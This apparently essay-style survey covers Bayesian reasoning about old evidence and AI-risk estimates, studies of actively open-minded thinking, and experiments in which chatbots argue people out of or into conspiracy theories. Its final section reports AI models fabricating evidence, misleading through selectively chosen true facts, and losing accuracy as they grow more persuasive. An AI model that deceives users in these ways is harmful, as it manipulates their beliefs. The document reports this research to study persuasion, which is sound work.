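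Whichever answer is right, the practical advice is much the same. A person should imagine that she doesn't yet know the familiar facts, then ask how probable they would be if the theory were true and how probable if it were false. A reader of Carlsmith's 2021 report already knew that companies race to release products and that software often does things its makers didn't intend. Both facts fit his argument well, but she would also expect them in a world where AI never causes a catastrophe, so their likelihood ratio can't be far above 1.

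This method needs care when the author knew the facts before building the theory. *The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success* warns that a theory derived partly from old evidence may fit it too closely, and that people may overestimate how probable the theory made that evidence. Velikovsky and his rivals had the ancient texts in front of them as they wrote, which must have made it easier to write histories that fitted them.

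### Theories one had never considered

In another of the Stanford Encyclopedia's examples, the first thing a physics student ever hears about general relativity is that it entails Mercury's orbit. This rightly makes her less confident in Newton's theory. Garber's answer doesn't cover her case, because she had no earlier credence in the entailment for the news to raise. Bayes' rule redistributes credence among possibilities a person has already considered, and Einstein's theory was new to her.

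*New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) proposes a way to extend the list, called open-minded Bayesianism. In its example, a food inspector secretly tests a restaurant's dishes for salmonella. She assumes that each dish has a 1% chance of infection if the kitchen takes proper precautions and a 20% chance if it doesn't. She orders five dishes, and all test positive. The probability of this is one in ten billion for a careful kitchen and about one in three thousand for a careless one. If she initially thought the two equally likely, she should now think carelessness more than three million times as probable as care.

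But five positives out of five would be surprising even in a careless kitchen, so she considers whether her test strips are contaminated, in which case every dish would test positive. She orders no more dishes and reassesses the results she already has. If she gives contamination the same initial credence as each of the other hypotheses, it is now 3,125 times as probable as a careless kitchen. Even if she had initially given it only a 1% chance and split the rest equally between the other two, it would now be about 63 times as probable.

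Wenmackers and Romeijn make room for such thoughts by adding a catch-all hypothesis, which says only that none of the listed hypotheses is true. When somebody thinks of a new hypothesis, she takes it out of the catch-all, gives it the credence it should have had at the start, and applies the old evidence to it. The hypotheses already on the list lose credence, but the ratios between them stay the same. If the inspector thought one of them twice as probable as another before, she should still think so.

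Wenmackers and Romeijn don't think the catch-all hypothesis can have a definite probability, since nobody can say how likely five positive tests would be if something unspecified were going on. The inspector can therefore compare her specific hypotheses with one another and work out what to believe if one of them is true, but she can't work out how probable any of them is overall. They accept this limitation to leave room for new theories. It is a serious drawback for anyone who wants a single figure for the risk from AI, but accepting it seems honest.

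Wenmackers and Romeijn's method may have another drawback. Under the usual assumptions, a Bayesian who keeps collecting evidence will eventually settle on the true hypothesis if it was on her list. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) shows that their method loses this guarantee, because she could keep adding false hypotheses that are each made to fit the evidence so far. The paper's solution is to stop old evidence from favouring new hypotheses, so that only later evidence can support them. This rule would have protected the young Alexander from much pseudohistory, but it would also deny Einstein's theory any credit for explaining the anomaly in Mercury's orbit, which was already known.

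*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) instead starts with a list of every reasonable hypothesis. Each one gets an initial probability of 2 to the power of −K, where K is the length in binary digits of the shortest computer program that describes it, so each extra digit halves the probability. This penalises theories made to fit, because a hypothesis that just writes the known data into the program needs a long program and starts with very little credence, while a simpler one starts with more. But no general procedure can calculate K, so people can only approximate it.

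Many readers of Carlsmith's report must have been in a position like the inspector's. Suppose that in 2021 a woman thought nuclear war twice as likely as an engineered pandemic to end civilisation, and had never considered AI. After reading the report, she should keep that two-to-one ratio but give some probability to AI as a third possibility. Wenmackers and Romeijn's method doesn't specify how much. The inspector had five test results that fitted neither of her original hypotheses, and these were her main reason to believe the new one. The reader had no such anomaly to explain, so the probability she gave to AI depended almost entirely on how plausible she found that possibility to begin with.

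### Cromwell's rule

Cromwell's rule says that only logical truths should have a probability of 1 and only logical falsehoods a probability of 0. The statistician Dennis Lindley named it after Oliver Cromwell, who in a 1650 letter begged the leaders of the Church of Scotland to think it possible that they might be mistaken.

Odds of zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio are still zero, so no amount of evidence can teach a person that a claim is true if she gives it no chance. Someone who gives it one chance in a million can reach about even odds after three independent observations, each with a likelihood ratio of 100. Wenmackers and Romeijn present their catch-all as a way of following the rule, since a person who divides all her credence among the theories she knows has given zero to every theory she doesn't know.

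The rule has exceptions, or at least awkward cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes someone who knows nothing about a coin's bias and spreads her credence evenly over every possible value between 0 and 1. Her credence that the bias is exactly 0.5 is then zero, because 0.5 is one point among infinitely many, yet she doesn't seem to be making a mistake. The usual way of updating also breaks the rule, because it gives a credence of 1 to whatever a person has just observed. Neither case does much to justify certainty that one's political opponents are wrong.

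Cromwell's rule may ease the dispute about Fantl's lifelong student of Zeno, who would have to be willing to move "significantly" to count as open-minded. Suppose the student begins with a credence of one in a billion that motion is impossible, and his failure to find a flaw in the argument has a likelihood ratio of 10 in favor of that conclusion. His credence should rise to about one in a hundred million. That is the same tenfold increase in odds as going from 1% to about 9%, though neither he nor his friends would notice the change. If his credence had started at exactly zero, no argument could have raised it.

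### Conservation of expected evidence

Suppose an engineer has a credence of 20% that a bridge has a hidden crack. Her test gives a warning with probability 0.8 if there is a crack and 0.3 if there isn't. Out of 100 bridges like this one, 20 are cracked, and the test will give a warning for 16 of those and for 24 of the 80 sound ones. Since 16 of the 40 warnings are correct, a warning should raise her credence to 40%. Of the 60 bridges that give no warning, 4 are cracked, so the absence of a warning should lower her credence to about 6.7%.

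She has a 40% chance of ending up at 40% and a 60% chance of ending up at 6.7%, and the average of these is 0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 6.7%, which is 20%, exactly where she started. It has to be, because the test only sorts the bridges into two groups, and the two groups together still contain the same 20 cracked ones. In general, if H is the claim and E is the evidence,

P(H) = P(E) × P(H given E) + P(not E) × P(H given not E)

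Eliezer Yudkowsky named this principle in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. His example is Friedrich Spee, a seventeenth-century priest who heard the confessions of many accused witches and noticed that the court counted everything against them. If a woman fled, the court took it as proof of guilt, and if she stayed, the court said the devil had prevented her from leaving. But if fleeing was evidence of guilt, staying had to be at least slight evidence of innocence.

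If a good argument for a claim would make someone more confident of it, then looking hard for one and finding only bad ones should make her less confident. And if she is sure before opening a book that it will make her more confident of the claim whatever it says, she shouldn't treat her increased confidence as evidence for the claim.

Under this principle, people can sometimes predict which way they will change their minds. As LessWrong's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* puts it, a high probability of weak evidence one way has to balance a low probability of strong evidence the other way. Someone who is 99% sure who won an election should expect to become slightly more confident when she opens a newspaper that will settle it. She has a 99% chance of going up by one percentage point and a 1% chance of going down by 99.

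### Predictable updating about AI risk

The newspaper example comes from *Predictable updating about AI risk* (Carlsmith, 2023), written about two months after the release of GPT-4. Carlsmith had noticed that each impressive new AI system made many people much more worried about catastrophe. That made sense if they hadn't expected such progress. But people who could foresee both the progress and their own alarm should have been more worried already.

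One of his examples uses GPT-6, which was then hypothetical. Suppose someone is 80% confident that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". She will put the probability of catastrophe at 50% if it is and at 10% if it isn't, so her credence today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. But GPT-6 is far away and doesn't feel real, so when someone asks her today she says 10%. Or she tries to work it out, guesses that a scary smart GPT-6 would take her only to 20%, and says 18%. In that case she should be willing to agree now that, if GPT-6 turns out scary smart, she will sell for $30 a ticket that pays $100 if there is a catastrophe. She expects the ticket to be worth $20 to her at that point, but she will then think it is worth $50.

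Carlsmith thinks he made this mistake himself. His 2021 report put the probability of catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the probability that anyone would build the relevant kind of AI by then at 65%. Together these imply that if people did build it, he would put the chance of catastrophe at about 8%. When he tried to imagine facing machines that surpassed humans in science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more worried than that. He soon decided that 5% had been too low.

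The principle also limits how confident people can be that their worry will grow. If someone's credence is 1%, and she thinks there is a chance p that it will rise to 10%, then p × 10% can't be more than 1%, because her other possible future credences can't be negative. So p is at most one in ten. In general, nobody should think there is more than a 1/x chance that their credence will rise to x times its current level.

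This limit is strict for people with very low estimates. Carlsmith cites David Thorstad, who had put the risk from AI at one in five million. Anyone with that credence should think there is at most a one in ten thousand chance of their estimate ever reaching 0.2%. Thorstad later called the figure too generous, and he doubts that estimating AI risk is good method. Another of Carlsmith's examples is a person who stays below one in a thousand because no paper in *Nature* has made the case. If she thinks there is more than a 10% chance that such a paper will appear, and it would raise her estimate to 1%, her estimate should already be above one in a thousand.

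People who are nearly certain of doom face the same limit. Someone who is 99.99% certain should think there is at most a 1% chance that their confidence will ever drop to 99%. Carlsmith remembers overhearing a worried person say in 2018 that he would accept empirical arguments for concern, but "only a priori arguments for comfort". This repeats the witch court's mistake, because if strange behaviour by AI systems is a reason to worry, good behaviour must be some reason to worry less.

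### When more worry later isn't a reason for more worry now

A person can think she will probably become more worried without having made a mistake. Carlsmith borrows an example from the researcher Katja Grace, in which someone in a boat is 80% sure that there is a waterfall two miles downstream. If there isn't, a sign one mile down will say so. If there is, she thinks there is a 10% chance that it is big enough to kill her. She therefore gives herself an 8% chance of dying, and there is an 80% chance that she will see no sign and raise that to 10%. A person who expects advanced AI but thinks it will probably be safe could be in a similar position, and grow steadily more worried as the AI gets closer. But the person in the boat can foresee a rise of only two points. If she finds herself at 50% when the sign doesn't appear, something besides the missing sign must have changed.

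Expecting to hold a belief later is also a reason to adopt it now only if one expects to have good grounds for it. Van Fraassen proposed a Reflection Principle, under which a person who knows that her future credence will be x should have a credence of x now. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the counterexample of a woman eating spaghetti for dinner who is sure that in a year she will have forgotten what she ate, but who shouldn't now doubt that it is spaghetti. Carlsmith gives the example of a person with a phobia of flying who knows that she will think a crash much more likely once she is on the plane.

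Carlsmith says he tends to trust his future self about AI because that self will have much more data. This is a good reason if the data are likely to be surprising, but he is mostly concerned with people whose fear jumps when they see what they expected. In April 2023 he opened a paper about 25 artificial characters who lived in a simulated town and held a Valentine's Day party. He felt more inclined to think that we live in a simulation, although a year earlier he would have been nearly certain that he would someday read something like it. He takes this to show that his gut feelings hadn't reflected something he already knew. He may be right, but the jump shows only that his earlier and later credences are inconsistent, not which of them is wrong.

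He also compares the person who sees advanced AI up close to a soldier, who knows what a casualty means even if a journalist has the accurate count. The soldier surely knows better how bad war is, but a probability is more like the count, and being on the battlefield may not help much with that. Carlsmith gave up his 5% because he expected to be more scared than that figure implied, so the same doubt applies to that decision. Dividing 5 by 65 is useful even without the fear, because anyone can check whether the arguments support the answer. A sceptic who does this and really believes the low number can keep it and expect to overreact when the time comes.

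In practice, people's estimates also go up and down for reasons that have little to do with evidence. Carlsmith reports that on some days he can't see how things could go well, while on others the argument strikes him as oddly specific. Grace suggested to him that people may be able to keep only part of their evidence in mind at once, so the number they give depends on which part they are thinking about. If so, a person who expects to feel 50% worried on some future day needn't raise her estimate now, because she may not have the reassuring evidence in mind that day.

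The principle also assumes that a person already has credences about everything she might learn or think of, which Wenmackers and Romeijn's inspector example shows is unrealistic. Carlsmith imagines someone being asked for the probability that the next American president will be a potato. She says one in 10^50, then changes it to one in 10^40 after thinking for another second. By the 1/x limit, she should have thought there was at most a one in ten billion chance that she would ever go so high. Carlsmith's own estimate more than doubled soon after 2021, and by the same limit he should have thought the chance of that was less than even. He allows that he may have received enough worrying evidence to justify the change, or that he may simply have been wrong the first time. He thinks that people in that position should say "oops" and move to the better number, even if it makes their earlier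 selves look like bad Bayesians.

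## Questionnaire studies: do open-minded people judge more accurately?

The example of the woman with 100 opinions used made-up numbers for the errors she corrected and the truths she gave up, and those numbers determined whether hearing the other side made her more accurate. Psychologists have tried to find out whether real people who are more open-minded judge more accurately. Typically they give volunteers a questionnaire about open-mindedness and a test with right answers, then check whether people who score higher on the questionnaire do better on the test.

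### The items on the scale

Most of this research concerns actively open-minded thinking, or AOT, an idea the psychologist Jonathan Baron introduced in the 1980s. It means weighing new evidence against a favoured belief, spending enough time on a problem, and considering other people's opinions carefully. In *The role of actively open-minded thinking in information acquisition, accuracy, and calibration*, Haran, Ritov and Mellers (2013) measured AOT with seven statements that people rate from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree). The statements include "People should take into consideration evidence that goes against their beliefs" and "People should revise their beliefs in response to new information or evidence."

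Someone who holds an engagement account could say that the statement about considering evidence describes open-mindedness and that the one about revising beliefs requires something more. Of the seven statements, two are about considering evidence, four are about changing one's mind, and one is about trusting intuition. Researchers combine the answers into a single score, so a person who thinks people should hear every argument but never change their minds can get the same score as someone who is mildly against both. The statement closest to Fantl's account is that letting an opposing argument convince you is a sign of good character. Fantl might not agree with it, since he thinks people should sometimes refuse to be convinced.

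### Looking again before answering

In the first of three studies by Haran and colleagues, 183 Americans looked at screens full of objects, such as 47 balls in four colours, for four seconds at a time. They had to say which kind of object was the most common and give a range that they were 80% sure contained the total number. They could look as often as they liked before answering, and looked 5.7 times on average. Their ranges contained the right number only 52% of the time.

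Haran and colleagues also measured three other traits that might make someone persistent: enjoyment of hard thinking, grit (perseverance towards long-term goals), and the wish to find the best option instead of a good enough one. Of the four traits, only actively open-minded thinking (AOT) predicted accuracy, largely because high scorers looked more times. The effect was modest, with AOT accounting for about 3% of the differences between people in picking the most common object and about 8% of the differences in how often their ranges were right.

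In the next study, 220 people were limited to two, five or eight looks. AOT no longer predicted accuracy, so the earlier advantage seems to have come from gathering more information rather than using it better. But, as Haran and colleagues point out, nobody had an opinion about the balls beforehand. The task therefore didn't test whether people revise their opinions, which is what most of the questionnaire's statements are about.

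In the last study, 200 people predicted the winners of ten American football games from an old season, and could ask for up to ten facts about each game, such as the teams' records. High scorers again asked for more facts, and they did better on the six games that the team with the better record won. The other four games were upsets, so the facts tended to favor the wrong team. People who asked for more facts did much worse on those games, and high scorers did slightly worse than low scorers, although the second difference could have been due to chance.

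Nobody can know beforehand which games will be upsets, and favourites win more often than they lose, so asking for facts is still a good policy. But the result fits Madison's point that open-mindedness needs a reasonably friendly environment, unlike Battaly's Oceania, where the available evidence would nearly always mislead people.

Political forecasting is a better test of willingness to revise, because people usually have political opinions before they start. *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement* (Stanovich and Toplak, 2023), a review of 25 years of work on AOT, cites a 2015 study by Mellers and others of predictions about world politics. The study found that open-mindedness was one of the factors associated with accuracy.

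### What people think of when they read "belief"

By 2007, the scale Stanovich used had grown to 41 items. Stanovich and Toplak now recommend 13, partly because some of the old items overlapped with the things researchers wanted to predict. For example, people lost points for agreeing with an item about looking to religious authorities for decisions on moral issues, but there was no matching item about looking to a university bioethicist. If a researcher then found that religious people were less open-minded, that would be partly because the scale itself measured religiosity.

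The items about revising beliefs caused a subtler problem. In several studies with short scales, where at least half the items were of this kind, AOT correlated at about −.6 to −.7 with measures of religiosity. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that knowing one thing doesn't help to predict the other.) In Stanovich and Toplak's own studies, which used a smaller share of such items, the correlation was between −.25 and −.40. They suspect that a religious person who reads the word "belief" thinks of God, while a secular person thinks of something like preferring Pepsi to Coke, which is much easier to give up. In *On the belief that beliefs should change according to evidence* (2020), Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues replaced "belief" with "opinion", and the correlation with religious belief weakened from −.42 to −.20. Stanovich and Toplak admit that they would have noticed the problem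 sooner if it had made secular people like themselves look worse.

Their 13-item scale avoids the word, but part of the difficulty remains. How willing people should be to revise an opinion depends on what the opinion is and how good their grounds for it are, which a general statement leaves out. The student who became a Platonist, an empiricist and a sceptic within one term would get full marks for disagreeing that changing your mind is a sign of weakness. Stanovich and Toplak accept that a higher score isn't always better. They think that most people would reason better if they were more flexible, but that someone as flexible as possible might have a pathologically unstable personality.

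It is unclear whether considering other views or revising one's own does more for accuracy. Stanovich and Toplak found that the items about revising predicted superstition and belief in conspiracy theories no better than the other items did. An analysis of the old 41-item scale by two other psychologists favored the items about revising, but most of the items they compared are no longer on the scale. People who agree with one kind of item also tend to agree with the other, so questionnaires may never separate the two very well.

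### Telling true claims from false ones

Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, used a 13-item scale in two studies. In one, 274 Democrats and Republicans judged whether 80 political headlines were true or false. In the other, 222 supporters and opponents of Covid-19 vaccines judged 80 statements about the vaccines. In each set, half the claims were true, and half favoured one side and half the other. This let Hubeny and colleagues separate three reasons why someone might believe a false claim: being bad at telling true from false, believing most claims, and believing claims because they suit their own side.

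The table gives the correlations for four of the traits they measured. In the last two columns, a positive number means more bias towards one's own side.

| Trait | True from false: politics | True from false: vaccines | Own-side bias: politics | Own-side bias: vaccines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOT | .28 | .37 | .13 | −.12 |
| Cognitive reflection (resisting tempting wrong answers) | .30 | .32 | .11 | −.12 |
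| Intellectual humility | .10 | .07 | −.09 | −.08 |
| Receptivity to nonsense | −.25 | −.22 | −.25 | −.02 |

AOT was among the better predictors of how well people told true from false, but a correlation of .28 leaves plenty of exceptions. If both scores follow a bell curve, about 59 of every 100 people in the upper half for AOT are also in the upper half for accuracy, compared with 50 by chance. With a correlation of .37, the number is about 62.

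High scorers were no more likely to believe claims in general and, if anything, were slightly more sceptical. This counts against the charge Hare tried to answer, that open-mindedness encourages credulity.

Surprisingly, Hubeny and colleagues found no reliable connection between intellectual humility and accuracy. They measured humility with statements such as one about questioning one's own opinions because they could be wrong, which is close to what Adler meant by open-mindedness. Perhaps knowing that one could be wrong improves accuracy only in people who then check their opinions.

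In *Trust and Contested Beliefs*, Stanovich and Toplak gave their 13-item scale of actively open-minded thinking (AOT) to a sample of American adults and asked them about old conspiracy theories, some of them true. Dolan (2026) reports in *Actively open-minded thinking protects against political extremism better than liberal ideology* that the sample had 682 participants and that the false theories included the idea that the 9/11 attacks were an inside job. AOT correlated at .36 with telling the true conspiracies from the false ones, compared with .21 for political liberalism. High scorers did better because they rejected the false theories (−.38), though they were hardly more likely than others to recognise the true ones (.04).

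People who suspected that hidden forces control events recognised more of the true conspiracies (.49), but they also believed more of the false ones (.77). High AOT scorers were less prone to that suspicion (−.26) and less inclined to believe whatever the government says (−.19). Someone who distrusted or trusted everything wouldn't show both tendencies.

### Impressive-sounding nonsense

To measure receptivity to nonsense, which psychologists call "bullshit receptivity", Hubeny and colleagues asked people to rate how profound ten randomly generated sentences were, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very). One sentence was "Hidden meaning transforms unparalleled abstract beauty." The average rating was about 2.6.

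People who found the sentences profound were worse at telling true claims from false ones. Hubeny and colleagues had expected them to believe more claims of both kinds, but that tendency was weak in the political study and even weaker in the vaccine study.

Hubeny and colleagues' analysis suggests that actively open-minded thinking (AOT) and receptivity to nonsense are opposite expressions of a single underlying trait, which also explains much of their connection with accuracy. This may seem surprising, since one might expect an open-minded person to look for meaning in an obscure sentence. However, rating a sentence as profound isn't quite the same as believing it, and a generous reader can find something in almost any string of grand words.

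### Being fair to the other side

Baron and his colleagues describe AOT as a set of dispositions aimed at avoiding myside bias, which is essentially the confirmation bias that Alsharif and Symons say open-mindedness corrects. The table gives little sign that AOT reduces this bias. In the political study, high scorers were slightly more biased towards their own side, though this difference disappeared once Hubeny and colleagues controlled for party. In the vaccine study, high scorers were slightly less biased, but the difference could have been due to chance.

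Stanovich and Toplak report the same from two decades of research. When people listed arguments for and against their own position on several issues, high scorers favoured their own side as much as anyone else did. In a 2016 study by Dan Kahan and Jonathan Corbin, liberals and conservatives with high AOT scores were further apart on climate change than those with low scores, though a later study didn't find this. Scott Alexander once joked that of the fifty or so known biases, only confirmation bias is destroying civilisation and the rest are "cute quirks". Stanovich and Toplak remark that AOT scores predict most of the other biases but not confirmation bias.

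Stanovich and Toplak think the difference between ordinary beliefs and convictions explains this. A visitor to another planet would readily accept that roses there are always brown, but she would dispute a claim that left-handed people there are morally inferior. High scorers may be able to set aside an ordinary belief while they work on a puzzle, but not a conviction that is part of who they are. Stanovich and Toplak add that myside bias isn't always irrational, because someone with good grounds for her view has some reason to distrust a source that contradicts it.

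A much larger dataset suggests a similar limit for analytical thinking, a trait related to AOT. In *Susceptibility to online misinformation*, Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2024) pooled 31 American experiments in which 11,561 people made 256,337 judgments of news headlines. Analytical thinking was measured with problems that have a tempting wrong answer. (If a bat and ball together cost $1.10 and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.) Analytical thinkers were clearly better at telling true headlines from false ones (an estimated effect of 0.66, compared with an average ability of 1.19). But they were also somewhat more inclined than other people to believe headlines that suited their party and reject those that didn't (0.16). Sultan and colleagues advise caution about this partisan effect because it is small and some large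 studies haven't found it.

The two findings are compatible, because a careful reader can catch more false headlines than a careless one and still be more willing to believe headlines that favor her own party.

The results of the conspiracy study seem more encouraging at first. Stanovich and Toplak included nine contested claims that they expected to appeal to liberals, for example that Donald Trump's campaign staged the attempt on his life in July 2024, and that most living white Americans are descended from slave owners. Liberals were more likely to agree with each of them. High AOT scorers tended to be liberal, but they were less likely than others to agree with five of the claims and no more likely to agree with the other four. Stanovich and Toplak conclude that high scorers can avoid the "partisan lure".

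That goes further than the evidence. As Dolan notes, the study had no matching claims to tempt conservatives. To show that AOT reduces bias, Stanovich and Toplak would have to compare the gap between liberals and conservatives among high scorers with the gap among low scorers. High scorers may simply have been better informed, or warier of sweeping statements.

### What a high score doesn't show

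Intelligence is a rival explanation for many of these correlations. Erceg, Greenberg and Cobeta (2024), in *Is IQ related to actively open-minded thinking?*, found a correlation of .43 between AOT and intelligence among 670 people. If intelligence had a correlation of .4 with the ability to tell true claims from false ones, AOT would have a correlation of about .17 with that ability (.43 × .4) without contributing anything itself. That is nearly half of the .37 in the vaccine study.

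Intelligence probably doesn't fully explain these results. Stanovich and Toplak report that AOT predicted performance on 17 of the 20 parts of their own test of rational thinking, even after they allowed for cognitive ability. It isn't yet clear whether intelligence explains the conspiracy study's findings, but Dolan says the researchers plan to investigate this next.

Even a correlation that survives this wouldn't show that becoming more open-minded makes anyone more accurate. People may instead come to approve of looking things up because doing so has often helped them. To find out, researchers would need experiments that change how people think.

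People can also approve of open-mindedness without practising it. Baron suggests they may sincerely endorse the standards on the questionnaire and follow them in most areas, but not where they are strongly committed to a view. Dan, the baseball fan who told his friends not to waste their time arguing with him, might agree that people should consider evidence against their beliefs. Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test*, add that hardly anyone wants to describe themselves as closed-minded. They also cite Janssen and colleagues, who found no set of items in the old 41-item scale that could validly rank people by how open-minded their thinking was.

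Brand and colleagues propose a test of how well people can give the other side's reasons. They asked 600 people to give three reasons for their own side and three for the other side on veganism, Brexit or Covid-19 vaccines. Other people then rated how much they agreed with the reasons, without knowing who had written them. A writer passed if her opponents agreed with her reasons for their side at least as much as with those their own side had written. Brand and colleagues found a high level of mutual understanding on all three topics, and those who passed were less likely to call their opponents ignorant, immoral or irrational.

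This is harder to fake than a questionnaire, but it only tests understanding. Khorasanee imagines a person who can explain relativity like a believer while making sure it never affects his own beliefs, and that person would pass easily.

All these studies also tested accuracy on questions whose answers the researchers could look up, and most participants judged only a headline or a single sentence. A reader of Carlsmith's report has to judge a long argument without such answers to check against. The young Scott Alexander might have been quite good at spotting false headlines, even though a book-length argument convinced him that the accepted dates of Egyptian history were wrong by centuries.

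## Experiments in persuasion: do convincing arguments tend to be true?

The young Alexander's habit of believing good arguments would have served him well if the true account of ancient history had usually been the most convincing. Believing convincing arguments makes people more accurate only if true claims are easier to argue for than false ones. If they aren't, finding an argument convincing has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and shouldn't change anyone's mind.

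Psychologists can test whether convincing arguments tend to be true by randomly assigning people to hear a case for or against claims that can be checked. It is hard to make a fair comparison with human advocates, because one may be a better debater or know more about the subject. A single chatbot can argue both sides of thousands of claims, and several recent experiments have used one.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

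In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked American adults to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, turned each answer into a short statement, and the participants rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The model then tried to talk them out of it in three rounds of conversation, which lasted about eight minutes on average. A control group chatted with the model about something unrelated.

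In the first of two experiments, belief fell by 16.8 points more among people who argued about their theory than in the control group. About 27% of those who argued ended up below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. In the second experiment, the difference was 12.3 points. Costello and colleagues contacted participants from the first experiment again after ten days and after two months, and found that the effect had not faded significantly. Belief fell less among people who called their theory extremely important to their view of the world, but it still fell by about 6 points.

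Evidence made quite a lot of difference to conspiracy beliefs here. Many psychologists had explained such beliefs as meeting a need, such as the need to feel in control or unique, and on that view evidence should have had little effect.

In 2026 the journal *Science* warned readers about problems with the study. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the paper and its published analysis applied the screening rules differently, and that a coding error had put stray rows in the public dataset. That September, Costello, Pennycook and Rand posted corrected data with 2,044 believers who gave complete answers, where the original paper had reported 2,190. In the corrected data, belief still falls by about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan says in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that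 he and his students reproduced the results in two experiments.

### Removing one ingredient at a time

The chatbot might have succeeded because it had good evidence, or because it was polite, tireless and apparently neutral. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested these explanations in *Just the Facts* by changing one feature of the conversation at a time. These are some results from their first experiment, which had 1,290 participants.

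| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| The AI aims to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| The AI keeps its replies short | 13.8 |
| Participants are told it is a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants are told the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| The AI may not use facts or reasoned arguments | 3.8 |

Only the last version did clearly worse than the standard one. Without facts, the model told more stories and appealed more to empathy, and people mostly kept their beliefs. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of 6 or 7 points, so some of the other changes may have had smaller effects.

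A second experiment, with 903 people, replaced the conversation with a single message written for each participant. Belief fell by 11.8 points, compared with 14.6 for a full conversation and 1.4 for a chat about something else. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports an experiment with 955 participants in which the method worked even when people thought they were talking to a human, so they don't seem to be simply deferring to a machine.

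Costello and colleagues reanalyzed the 2024 data and found that the conversation had a larger effect on people who scored higher on actively open-minded thinking (AOT), by 3.7 points for each standard deviation. They had measured AOT only at the follow-up, about twelve days after the conversation, so people who had changed their minds might have described themselves as more open-minded afterwards. This is less likely because the treatment and control groups ended up with about the same AOT scores.

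Encouragingly, people responded to reasons much more than to charm, and those who approve of changing one's mind changed theirs more. But the chatbot nearly always argued for the truth, and people who can be talked out of a false theory may be just as easy to persuade of a new one.

### Talking people into them

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans for a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then told a chatbot either to refute it or to argue that it was true. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false, so the chatbot arguing against a theory was usually right.

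In the first study, 1,092 people talked to a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed. Their average belief in a conspiracy theory started at about 55. It fell by 12.1 points when the model argued against the theory and rose by 13.6 when it argued in favour. The difference in size between these two changes could easily be due to chance. The standard GPT-4o was about as persuasive in both directions. Participants rated the arguments *for* the conspiracy as slightly stronger (4.1 out of 5, compared with 3.8) and said they had learned more new information from them.

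One participant thought there was a 49% chance that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. After GPT-4o supplied invented evidence, the estimate rose to 99%. It fell to 10% after a second conversation corrected the false claims.

This was an extreme case, but the correction worked for most people. In the first study it lowered belief by 19 points, to below its starting level. However, the correction always came last, and people were told at the same time that the first chatbot had misled them, so the result doesn't show that people settle on the truth once they hear both sides. A fair test would also have let the conspiracy theorist reply, as Velikovsky's defenders did each time Alexander thought the matter was closed.

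The evidence that truth has an advantage was stronger among the people whose beliefs changed most. When the model argued against the theory, 16% of participants moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% when it argued in favour. False arguments persuaded many people that the theory might have some truth to it, while true ones more often made them give it up.

In a later study, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues also asked people to write a social media post about their conspiracy theory and say whether they would share it. Hearing the case against the theory lowered the share willing to publish a supportive post by 24 percentage points, while hearing the case for it raised that share by 9 points at most. So people whose private belief in a theory had grown were still reluctant to endorse it publicly, perhaps because they were less sure than their ratings suggested.

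### Misleading people with true statements

In the third study, the instructions required the model to use only accurate arguments. It refuted conspiracy theories as well as before, lowering belief by 11.0 points, but now raised belief by only 4.6 points when it argued in favour. This was partly because, in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote the theory, it made little attempt to do so and often argued against it.

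Even so, when the model did comply, it was nearly two-thirds as persuasive as the standard version. It could do this by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out the context, like the advocate who had ten facts and showed a listener only the three that suited him. Checking each statement wouldn't reveal the problem. In the first two studies, even the most accurate quarter of the conversations promoting a conspiracy raised belief by about 11 points.

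An honest advocate therefore helps, but listeners can't easily tell whether they have one. The last study used four of the most advanced models of the time and allowed them to invent evidence. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the conspiracy theories, and people who talked to it believed them less afterward. Gemini 3 Pro followed the instructions and raised belief by 16 points, even though a fact-check found 89% of its claims supporting the theories false. Claude Opus 4.6 made false claims less than half as often and raised belief by 23 points.

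### Political arguments with 77,000 people

If listeners can't tell true claims from false ones during a conversation, a persuader becomes more persuasive by making more claims, true or false. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, found roughly this in three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Each participant discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 AI models, which tried to persuade them of a particular position. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation.

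Hackenburg and colleagues tested eight styles of persuasion. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was told only to be as persuasive as it could. Appealing to the listener's moral values worked less well than that basic instruction. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than a point. Across the eight styles, each extra checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

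The models were less accurate when they made more claims. Overall, 81% of their claims were accurate, according to an automated check that agreed well with professional fact-checkers. But when Hackenburg and colleagues told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use information, it made more than 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, and the accurate share fell from 78% to 62%. Training that made some models more persuasive also made them slightly less accurate. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 19% overall.

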